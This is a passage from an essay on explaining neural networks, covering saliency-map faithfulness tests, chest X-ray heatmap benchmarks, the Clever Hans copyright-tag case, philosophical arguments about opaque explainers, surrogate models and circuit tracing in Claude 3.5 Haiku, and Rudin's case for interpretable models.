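Binder and colleagues proved that uninformative noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test, since two random maps rarely resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank whether the later layers are trained or random. When they covered regions of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of relevance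 propagation did much better than the gradient methods that had beaten them on the randomization test. Some of them had helped invent relevance propagation and so had a stake in this result, but that does not affect the proof about noise.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' work, even "necessary" is too strong if it means that a map must change completely. But a map that does not change at all is still a bad sign, and new methods continue to produce such maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of a network and found that maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, so they would have looked the same if those layers had learned nothing.

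Covering tests have weaknesses too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others, but it warns that the result of a covering test depends on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the score for the network's answer or for the correct one. Because there is no agreed test, a claim that a heatmap is "faithful" means little unless readers know how the researchers checked it.

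### Heatmaps against radiologists' markings

Another approach is to compare heatmaps with experts' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven heatmap methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. The researchers combined 30 networks to produce the heatmaps. The comparison included only cases in which the networks had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses did not count against the heatmaps.

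Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heatmap methods. Averaged over the ten findings, though, its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the points radiologists chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%, and was not statistically significant for three findings. The maps did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

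The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most puzzling. The networks detected them almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 out of 1, yet the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The problem could lie in the networks or in Grad-CAM, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. Their benchmark therefore measures whether heatmaps agree with radiologists, not whether they are faithful to the networks.

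Larger networks are not a reliable remedy, as the title of *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) makes plain.

### Do heatmaps help people?

Heatmaps might still be useful in practice. The most direct way to find out is to show people some heatmaps and then ask them to predict the network's answers for new images. The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) follow this design. One of them uses a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves, so participants who just name the right animal will predict its answers badly. *VisionLogic* (2025) adds a control group that sees no explanations. Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite a related definition of comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply a model to new cases after studying it briefly.

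Many recent studies measure something easier. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps of pictures with at least two objects and chose the object they thought the model was focusing on. This tests whether a map is legible, but a legible map can still be false. Clinicians in the *PulmoX-Net* study rated 100 heatmaps for plausibility and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5. All of the maps came from X-rays the network had classified correctly, so we cannot tell from the score whether a map would have warned anyone of a mistake.

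*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more impressive result. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and were 96.7% accurate. When they read them again with Grad-CAM heatmaps, their accuracy rose to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But the reading with heatmaps always came second, and anyone may be faster and more accurate when reading the same scans again. Without a group that did the readings in the opposite order, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps.

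*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared groups more fairly. Experts received explanations in terms of named concepts, which they could correct. Those who had only these explanations were 75% accurate, and those who also had heatmaps were 81.7% accurate. The sample was small, and if heatmaps made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 9% of the time, but the result fits the boat argument fairly well. The heatmaps may have helped because the experts already had the concepts and did not have to guess what the colored region showed.

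Some evidence also suggests that explanations fail when people need them most. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* cites a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. I take that result more seriously than high ratings for plausible maps.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Heatmaps have also led to discoveries. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes small patches of an image with statistics. They recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

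The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older model's marked the lower left corner of the photograph, where the researchers found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had one, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

To test their suspicion, the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture. The older model no longer recognized the horse, but the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified the car as a horse.

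The same model recognized boats mostly by the water under them. It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an airplane. The neural network, by contrast, relied on the boat's silhouette, much as a person would.

Neural networks can learn such shortcuts too. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a heatmap of a neural network trained on the same collection gave the copyright tag high relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their own network recognized airplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue in pictures of airplanes. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps one by one, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps. They confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

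These cases are the best argument for heatmaps, and they do not contradict Kovalerchuk and colleagues. The map marked a corner of the horse picture, but people recognized the copyright tag there, guessed why it might matter, and edited pictures to establish that the model depended on it. Without the map, they would have had little reason to test that corner.

It also helped that anyone can recognize a line of text. If a network relied on a faint lung texture that radiologists have no name for, a heatmap could mark the right place and they might still see nothing unusual there. They would then not know what to remove from one X-ray and paste into another.

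### Missing concepts and unfaithful maps

The horse map was faithful, at least about the tag, but a person had to identify the tag. Anyone could see a bird in Guided Backpropagation's map, but the map was not faithful, since it was nearly the same when the network had learned nothing. The evidence on faithfulness varies with the method, the network and the test, so better methods may well make heatmaps more faithful. But no heatmap supplies the missing concept, because every heatmap consists of scores attached to places.

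A result from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* comes close to isolating the missing concept. The last steps of one of the study's two networks are so simple that its map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, adds up to the network's score, apart from a constant and a fixed scaling factor. The map therefore breaks the score down exactly across the cells of the final grid, though each cell can draw on a wide area of the X-ray. The map also passed the randomization test.

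The researchers tested whether how strongly the color was concentrated on the chest could separate correct flags from false alarms. At the hospital that supplied the training data, a random correct flag had a more concentrated map than a random false alarm only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The correct flag had the higher network confidence 65% of the time. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the figure for the maps rose to 62%, but much of that increase came from a different mix of findings, and confidence still did better.

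According to the researchers, a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a real disease. To tell the two apart, a radiologist would need to know what the network had found there, which a more accurate map of the same kind would not show.

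## Whether an explanation needs an explainer that is itself understood

A program could try to supply the name that a heatmap leaves out. Suppose a language model reads the X-ray network's activations and writes "nodule with an irregular border" under the colored patch. The radiologist understands the sentence but not the language model, which is probably larger than the network it describes. A critic would say that she has only exchanged one mystery for another. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

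1. An explanation must give its reader an understanding of why the output occurred.
2. A reader can't gain understanding from an explanation if she doesn't understand the explainer that produced it.
3. The radiologist doesn't understand the language model.
4. So its sentence doesn't help her understand why the network flagged the scan. She began with one thing she didn't understand, and now she has two.

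The third premise is true of her, though perhaps not of everyone, since Zednik stresses that opacity is relative to a person. Erasmus and colleagues would reject the first premise because they don't require an explanation to be understandable, but she wanted to understand the flag. So the argument depends on the second premise, which even Kovalerchuk and colleagues can't hold strictly. They call explaining one black box with another an acceptable first step, which it couldn't be if the premise were true.

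### The chain of whys

The second premise looks like a special case of the general principle that nothing can help us understand unless we already understand it. Shaffer (2020) sets out the problem this raises, as critics of explanation see it. If an explanation works only when somebody has already explained whatever does the explaining, then every explanation needs another one before it. The chain could end only in facts that explain others and need no explanation themselves. There don't appear to be any such facts, so it would follow that nobody has ever explained anything.

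The philosopher Peter Lipton called this the why-regress and considered it harmless. *What Good Is an Explanation?* gives the example that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth. This is a good explanation even though it leaves open why the two periods are equal. Lipton concludes that an explanation can provide understanding without being understood itself, because understanding isn't a substance that the explanation passes on. In his book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he writes that "explanations need not themselves be understood", as quoted in Apologetics 315's *Book Review* (2010).

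Lipton also uses the regress to test theories of what understanding is. One theory holds that we understand something when an explanation connects it with what is familiar. If only familiar things can explain, this theory fails the test, because something we don't yet understand can still explain something else. Lipton prefers the theory that explanations give information about causes, which easily passes because we can know that one event caused another without knowing what caused the first. So someone can correctly say which internal state of a neural network led to an output without knowing why training produced that state.

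The critic can drop the general principle and keep a narrower demand. There are at least three, and people often run them together:

- The stated reason needs an explanation of its own. If the network flagged the scan because of a nodule, somebody must also say why nodules raise its score.
- The reader must understand the method, which here means how the language model got from a list of numbers to the word "nodule".
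- The reader must have good grounds for thinking that the method is reliable, whether or not she knows how it works.

### Opium and gravity

A reason can explain something even when nobody can explain the reason itself. Newton admitted that he couldn't say what caused gravity, yet gravity explains Kepler's laws. In Molière's last comedy, from 1673, a candidate doctor is applauded for saying that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. He can't say what gives opium this virtue, but the case of gravity shows that this alone doesn't make his answer a bad explanation.

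The problem with the dormitive virtue is that it tells us little. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that the candidate's answer is true, because opium does have some property that makes people sleep, but uninformative. It implies only that people who take opium will get sleepy, whereas Newton's theory of gravity also had consequences for tides and comets, and so could have turned out wrong in many ways. The answer does at least place the cause in the opium and not in the warm bedroom. A heatmap that marks a patch of lung is about as informative, since it places the cause of the network's output in that patch and not elsewhere in the image.

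An explanation of a network can merely rename what it is meant to explain, like the "dormitive virtue" once said to explain why opium causes sleep. Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the network flags pneumonia, name it the "pneumonia neuron", and explain each flag by saying that this neuron was active. This tells us almost nothing about why the network flagged the image. If they then discover that the neuron responds to hazy white areas, and that the flag disappears when they switch the neuron off, they have started to explain the flag. Whether the explainer is opaque makes no difference here, because anyone can follow the procedure that led to the empty explanation, and an opaque model might have suggested the informative one.

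### Trusting a telescope

When Galileo published his first telescope observations in 1610, nobody had a satisfactory theory of how the instrument worked. Kepler's account of how its lenses form images came out the following year. But even without a theory, anyone could point the telescope at a distant building and walk over to check whether it had shown the building correctly.

Some observers thought this wasn't enough. Martin Horky, who attended a demonstration in Bologna, wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, showing single stars as double. Horky was wrong to dismiss what Galileo had seen, but his worry was fair, because an instrument that shows buildings accurately may still distort planets. Other astronomers soon saw Jupiter's moons through their own telescopes, and these sightings probably did more to settle the matter than optical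 theory.

Philosophers of science often make this point about instruments. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) refers to Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes. In one of Hacking's examples, manufacturers draw a large grid with a letter in each square, then shrink it to make a tiny metal grid. A person who looks at the tiny grid through a microscope sees the same letters, so she has good evidence that the microscope shows what is there, even if she knows no optics.

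Understanding a method still helps, because then we can work out where it will fail. Researchers could see from the formula for gradient times input, for instance, why its heatmaps can show an outline even when the gradients are random. Users of an opaque explainer have to find such failures by testing and may miss the ones they don't think to test for.

Some critics make a similar complaint about neuroscience, saying that researchers who model the brain with deep networks are replacing one black box with another. A formula from 1986 estimates arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Its users can easily understand it, though they know its assumptions are false. A neural network from 2012 that does a similar job is accurate but opaque. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta sees a trade-off here between prediction and understanding.

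Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and that a model can help with this even if it is hard to understand. This is right, and it also applies to a radiologist who wants to understand the X-ray network, not the language model. But Crook and Kästner expect researchers to do a good deal of interpreting before they learn much from their models, so the reply doesn't support a hospital that buys an opaque explainer and never examines it.

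### What an expert tells you

Lipton has an example that seems to favor the critic. A computer adviser tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, meaning that pieces of your files are scattered across it. She is honest and knows her job, so you have an excellent reason to believe her, but trusting her doesn't help you understand why the disk is fragmented.

Now suppose she adds that the disk is nearly full, so the computer has to split new files among the small gaps that remain. You now understand why the disk is fragmented, although you still don't know how she found out. Your understanding came from what she told you, and her methods and reputation matter only to whether you should believe it.

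The second premise wrongly treats the source of an explanation as part of the explanation. The radiologist knows what a nodule is and why an irregular border is worrying. If the sentence under the heatmap is true, she now understands something about the flag that she didn't before, regardless of how the language model produced the sentence. But she may have no grounds for believing it.

Lipton distinguished two ways in which an explanation can be the best available (quoted in Apologetics 315). It can be the likeliest, meaning that the evidence supports it most strongly, or the "loveliest," meaning that it would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that this is often reasonable. But loveliness is a poor guide when the explanation comes from a language model. Developers train these models on human writing and often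 on human ratings of their answers, so we should expect their explanations to be lovely whether or not they are true.

The network's output may not show which explanation is right either. Lipton points out that the main evidence for an explanation can be the thing it explains. A galaxy's motion away from us explains why its light is shifted toward red, and astronomers know about the motion largely because of the shift. This is fine as long as the evidence favors one explanation over its rivals. But if a network labels a picture "boat", it may have recognized the mast or the water, or responded to a thin vertical line. Each would account for the label, so the label alone doesn't favor any of them.

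When we rely on human experts, we can ask follow-up questions, get a second opinion or look up their record, and a doctor who is often badly wrong may lose her license. Someone has to build equivalent safeguards for an opaque explainer.

### The little man in the head

Philosophers of mind have an older version of the worry about explaining one black box with another. Suppose someone explains vision by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where a little man, or homunculus, looks at it. This doesn't explain how the little man sees. If he has a picture in his own head, he needs a smaller man to look at it, and so on without end.

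Daniel Dennett's answer, in his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, was to replace the little man with a committee. An engineer who wants to build a computer that understands questions in English first divides the task among parts with jobs such as remembering or evaluating, as if they were people. The engineer then divides each part into smaller and less clever ones, until the last parts only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so no cleverness is left unexplained. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still thinks this is basically right but regrets the picture of an orderly committee. He now believes that brain cells compete with one another, and that he stopped the regress "at least one step too early".

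A neural network easily meets Dennett's requirement, because each neuron only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, but the radiologist learns nothing about her scan from knowing this.

Using one large language model to explain another of the same size doesn't break Dennett's rule, even though the explainer is as clever as the target. The rule concerns a homunculus, which is part of the person and does the person's seeing. The explaining model is not part of the target and does none of its work, so the target would give the same output if someone switched the explainer off. The explainer is more like a doctor, whom nobody expects to be simpler than the patients she examines.

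Dennett's rule does apply to the explanation itself. An explanation that the target answered a question correctly because one of its components "understood the question" only attributes the puzzling ability to a component, without explaining it. It would be just as unhelpful if it came from a person or a ten-line program.

Not everyone accepts the rule even there. Sober argues that a homunculus as clever as its owner could explain a single event. If surgeons found a little man in someone's head who looked at images and worked the limbs, they would have learned how that person avoids walking into walls. Similarly, an animal may digest its food because parasites in its gut digest it. But these discoveries wouldn't explain what seeing or digestion is. One language model might likewise correctly report why another gave a certain answer without explaining what it takes for such a model to understand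 a question. That gap wouldn't matter to a radiologist who only wants to know why one scan was flagged, but it would matter to a scientist who wants to know how language models work.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, goes further and denies that there is any fallacy. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody objects that this explanation is empty. She suggests that such explanations work because we are already familiar with the ability in question and have an objective standard for telling when something has it. The standard for rotation is a set of equations that apply to both planets and ballerinas.

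Figdor's second condition helps us judge explanations of networks. Saying that a component "recognizes nodules" can help explain a flag if researchers can test whether it does. They might show the network many nodules, along with blood vessels that look like nodules, and see whether the component responds only to the nodules. Without such a test, "recognizes nodules" may explain no more than "dormitive virtue" does.

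### One explanation turned into another

Erasmus and colleagues think we already have explanations of neural networks and only need to interpret them. In their example, an 18-layer network sorts mammograms by breast density. Someone could explain one of its classifications by listing the brightness of every pixel and the value of every weight, then deriving the output. Schuster and Boge doubt that this fits the traditional account of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues borrow, because that account requires a law of nature or something like one, and it is odd to think of a trained network as a law.

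People can make such an explanation easier to understand by restricting it to a single patient, by replacing a complicated function with a simpler one that gives nearly the same results, or by replacing its terms. Suppose that, according to the original explanation, a variable v matters to the classification. If someone investigates the system and finds that v stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray, they can replace "v" with "white tissue", and a radiologist can then follow the explanation.

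If this is right, an opaque explainer is a kind of translator, and using one isn't absurd. But Erasmus and colleagues also say that an interpretation has to show how the new explanation relates to the old one. In the example, somebody found out what v stood for. A language model that writes "nodule with an irregular border" supplies the new explanation but leaves out this step, so the radiologist can't compare the translation with the original. She could ask to see how the model produced the translation. Someone else could also compare many of the model's translations with originals whose meaning is known, and learn how often they are right without knowing how the model works.

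### Track records

Reliabilists are philosophers who think a good enough record can justify trust in a method. Durán and Jongsma applied this idea to medical AI in 2021. They hold that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone understands that process.

Doboszewski and Elder defend a similar view for the Event Horizon Telescope, the group of radio observatories that produced the first picture of a black hole. The telescope collects data faster than scientists can analyze it. An image published in 2025, for instance, used observations from 2021. Neural networks could speed up the analysis, but astronomers can't see how the networks reach their results.

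Doboszewski and Elder would trust such a network on familiar kinds of observation if it learned from varied data, researchers track its possible biases, and it has passed tests where other methods have already given the answer. For unfamiliar kinds of observation, it must also agree with independent methods. When these conditions hold, they see little reason to insist on networks that people can interpret.

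One of their examples shows why they are careful. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains, and it could do so to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, and because the model was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily tell why. If they had tested it only on galaxies from the first program, it would have looked excellent.

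Schuster and Boge are less convinced that testing can replace understanding. They ask how anyone can judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. The horse classifier also had good results, even though it relied on a copyright tag.

This worry is greater for explainers than for the networks they explain. A biopsy can show whether the network was right to flag a lung, but not whether it relied on the nodule. Without knowing the right explanations, researchers can't measure how often an explainer gives them. They can get around this in part by testing explainers on networks when they already know what those networks rely on, as they did with pictures of several objects, only one of which mattered. An explainer that picks out the right object in thousands of such cases deserves some trust. But Horky's question about the telescope still applies, because an explainer that works where researchers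 can check it may not work as well on a hospital's network, where they can't.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a hospital had found a way to test an explainer on 1,000 scans, and the network was right about 900 of them and wrong about 100. The explainer gave the true reason for 864 of the correct outputs and 36 of the mistakes, so it was right 90% of the time. But it was wrong about 64 of the 100 mistakes, so a doctor who relied on the 90% figure would be misled most often when the network was wrong.

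### When an opaque explainer does no harm

The radiologist therefore doesn't have to understand the explainer, and nobody has to explain all of its output. But its explanations must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and its track record must come from cases like hers, including cases where the network was wrong. Above all, someone must be able to check an explanation without relying on the explainer.

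The researchers who found the copyright tag tested the idea they got from the heatmap by editing photographs. The result would have been just as convincing if the idea had come from a language model or a lucky guess. An engineer could run a similar test on the nodule by smoothing its border in the image and running the network again. If the border was the reason for the flag, the score should fall, and it should fall less when the engineer makes an equally large change elsewhere in the image. Researchers can also run such tests inside a network. For example, they can replace a language model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state and see whether its answer changes to match.

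The check must actually be independent. A second language model may agree with the first because both learned the same mistakes from the same text. Doboszewski and Elder raise this problem about PRIMO, a method that sharpens black hole images. PRIMO takes some of its assumptions from earlier results, so its agreement with those results is weaker evidence than it looks. If a hospital uses a third model to check the second, it will need grounds for trusting the third. This regress is harmful, unlike Lipton's, because each new model needs support and adds none that anyone can verify. It stops when someone changes the target model or its input and looks at the output, which anyone can see even if the target is a black box.

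The radiologist doesn't have to test the explanations herself. Engineers can test a sample and tell her how many passed, and she can trust their report much as she trusts a laboratory's blood test. An explanation that passes may still be incomplete, because other features may also have affected the network's output. The test itself can mislead if an edited image is so unlike a real X-ray that the network responds to the editing. An untested explanation can still be a useful hint about where to look.

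## Simple models that approximate or replace the network

Someone who distrusts an opaque explainer might ask for one simple enough to read in full. A surrogate model is meant to be this. It is a simple model that imitates the network, and people read it in the network's place. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. To build a surrogate, its developers would

1. collect or invent a large number of loan applications,
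2. run the network on each application and record its answer,
3. fit a small decision tree or a list of rules to those answers, ignoring whether the borrowers actually repaid, and
4. read the tree or the list as an account of the network.

A surrogate for a network that decides on loans might consist of three rules: refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, refuse anyone else who missed a payment last year, and approve the rest. A loan officer can follow every step and knows all the terms. But the fitting program chose these rules only because they reproduce the network's answers. The network may never compare debt with income, and may rely instead on something that usually goes along with debt, such as postal code. The officer therefore can't tell from the rules why they match the network.

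A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. Developers can convert some networks into exactly equivalent trees, but these tend to be enormous. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers often use a surrogate's size, such as a tree's depth, as a proxy for how hard it is to understand. None of the work they reviewed had measured how long people need to understand a surrogate.

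LIME, a popular method from 2016, imitates the network only for applications similar to one applicant's. It makes many slightly altered copies of that application and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. LIME and SHAP both have linear models at their core, as Huber and colleagues point out, so their objections to treating weights as measures of importance apply here too.

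The explanation also depends on how far the copies stray from the original. Suppose the network refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and otherwise ignores debt, and the applicant's debts are at 35%. If the software varies them by up to 3 percentage points, the answer never changes, and debt gets a weight of zero. If it varies them by up to 20 points, debt looks very important. Each result is correct for the range the software tried, but an applicant who hears only one of them could easily be misled.

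### What 95% agreement can hide

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network. Guidotti and colleagues stress that fidelity measures agreement with the network, not with the truth. A good surrogate should therefore reproduce the network's mistakes.

If a tree agrees with the bank's network on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, its fidelity is 95%. Suppose that all 500 disagreements are among the 600 self-employed applicants. The tree then agrees with the network on only 100 of those 600, or about 17%. An officer who used the tree to explain the network's decisions to self-employed applicants would get the network's decision wrong five times out of six.

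High fidelity can also mean very little. If the network approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain how the network decides. The bank could report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals, and for each group of applicants, but it would have to know which groups to check.

The figure also doesn't cover applications unlike those in the sample. Kovalerchuk and colleagues warn against relying on the tree's predictions or explanations to represent the network in those cases. Developers can partly fix this by adding invented applications to the sample, since the network can produce an output for any application. But if they combine values at random, they will create impossible applications, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the tree will partly describe how the network handles those.

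Even if a simple model agreed perfectly with the network, that wouldn't establish why the network decides as it does. A medical school in London once screened applicants with a program that made no reference to ethnicity. According to Guidotti and colleagues, the program still discriminated, because it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth. A decision tree fitted to the program's decisions using only other information, such as exam grades and home addresses, might have matched many of them without revealing that the program used surnames.

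### Replacement models built from readable parts

A newer kind of surrogate imitates what happens inside the network as well as its outputs, which are all that a loan tree imitates. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes surrogates of this kind for language models, called replacement models. Language models mostly alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each word. The researchers replaced those neurons with "features", artificial neurons that often respond to a single recognizable concept.

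Training pushes the features to jointly reproduce the original neurons' output at each layer, with as few features as possible active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical word or piece of a word. People then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it. These labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where the researchers labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "6 plus 9".

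These surrogates aren't very good by the ordinary measure of fidelity. The best one for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next piece of text as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident. It also excluded prompts the original got wrong.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction wherever the features don't fully reproduce a layer's output. If the true output is 10 and the features account for 8, an "error node" supplies the missing 2. These corrections make the surrogate give the original model's answer on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The researchers say that it doesn't guarantee that both models work in the same way.

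The researchers draw an attribution graph from the corrected surrogate. Each feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times the strength of the connection between them, so a feature with activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the less important ones and a person groups the remaining features by meaning. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

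### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorized that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

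In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route to "Austin". Because the graph described the surrogate, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

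Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that the test reduces the explanation's dependence on the surrogate without removing it. The Texas and California features belong to the surrogate, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original. If the surrogate had badly misrepresented the original, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. Their conclusion seems right, and for an explanation of this one answer the reduction is large. Agreement on ordinary prompts, however extensive, could not have shown as much.

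The test is less precise than it sounds. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once, and suppressed them by pushing them to negative values, which is more drastic than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried a change at several layers and kept the version with the largest effect. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they saw the results, so they couldn't adjust them to fit. They also give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because their procedure guarantees some of the predicted changes inside the model.

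When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the surrogate and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. So a graph may be more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The early graphs also took the attention layers as given, so for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed little more than that the model answered B because B was marked as the correct option, not how it knew that the war ended in 1945. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature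 Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention.

### A surrogate that skips a step

The Texas test can check a step that the graph shows, but it is much less help with a step that the graph leaves out. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this with a network small enough to set every weight by hand. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer outputs yes only if both pairs differ.

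The researchers then trained a surrogate of the kind used for Claude on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the network's output with 100% fidelity, but by the wrong mechanism, a lookup table. Each of four features detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and produced that answer directly. The surrogate's second-layer features were never active. In the real network the second layer is essential, and cutting its connection to the first layer destroys the answer.

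The training objective encourages this because it penalizes active features, but adds little further penalty when an early feature that is already active also writes to later layers. There are signs of the same pattern in real language models. In a surrogate for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and in one for Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, since nobody knows the true mechanism in those models.

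If the Dallas graph had shown only a direct route from Dallas to Austin, nobody would have had an obvious reason to look for Texas as an intermediate step. An engineer could still have found that step by experimenting on the original network, but the surrogate would have been misleading.

### Rudin's case for glass-box models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes. Her first argument was that if a surrogate always agreed with the network, it could make the decisions itself and nobody would need the network. A surrogate that sometimes disagrees gives a wrong account of the network in those cases, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which cases they are.

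The bank's tree disagrees with the network on 500 of 10,000 applications. Suppose the network is right about 9,000 of the 10,000. Each application has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The tree must therefore be right about at least 8,500 applications and at most 9,500. It could be worse than the network or better, and if it is better, the bank has no reason to keep the network. The bank can find out which model is better by checking how the disputed loans turned out, at least where it granted them.

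One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated Black people who did not reoffend as high risk about twice as often as white people who did not. They also fitted a model to the scores, and that model used race. Rudin objected that this didn't show that COMPAS used race, since the real formula might depend on age and criminal history in a way that the fitted model couldn't capture. The difference in error rates exists whether or not COMPAS uses race, but a surrogate model can't show what causes it.

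Rudin also denied that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. She pointed to a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and for anyone with more than three previous offenses. A defendant can check such a prediction and dispute it if the court has miscounted the offenses, but a typing error may go unnoticed when the formula is secret.

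The argument about fidelity applies to any surrogate that people use to learn a network's decisions, but it is weaker against the Texas experiment, which tested the original model directly. The claim about accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offenses. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. A readable model may still be unjust, as the rule about young men shows, but people can at least see the rule they object to.

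### General Line Coordinates

Kovalerchuk and colleagues would build the glass-box model from drawings of the data in General Line Coordinates. These draw each patient as a connected line, which can show many more measurements than the two shown by a dot on an ordinary graph. In one version, the software groups the measurements in pairs, plots each pair on its own small graph, and joins the points. A patient with the values 3, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 6 becomes a line from (3, 2) to (1, 4) to (2, 6). The method's inventors call it lossless because anyone can recover all six numbers from the drawing.

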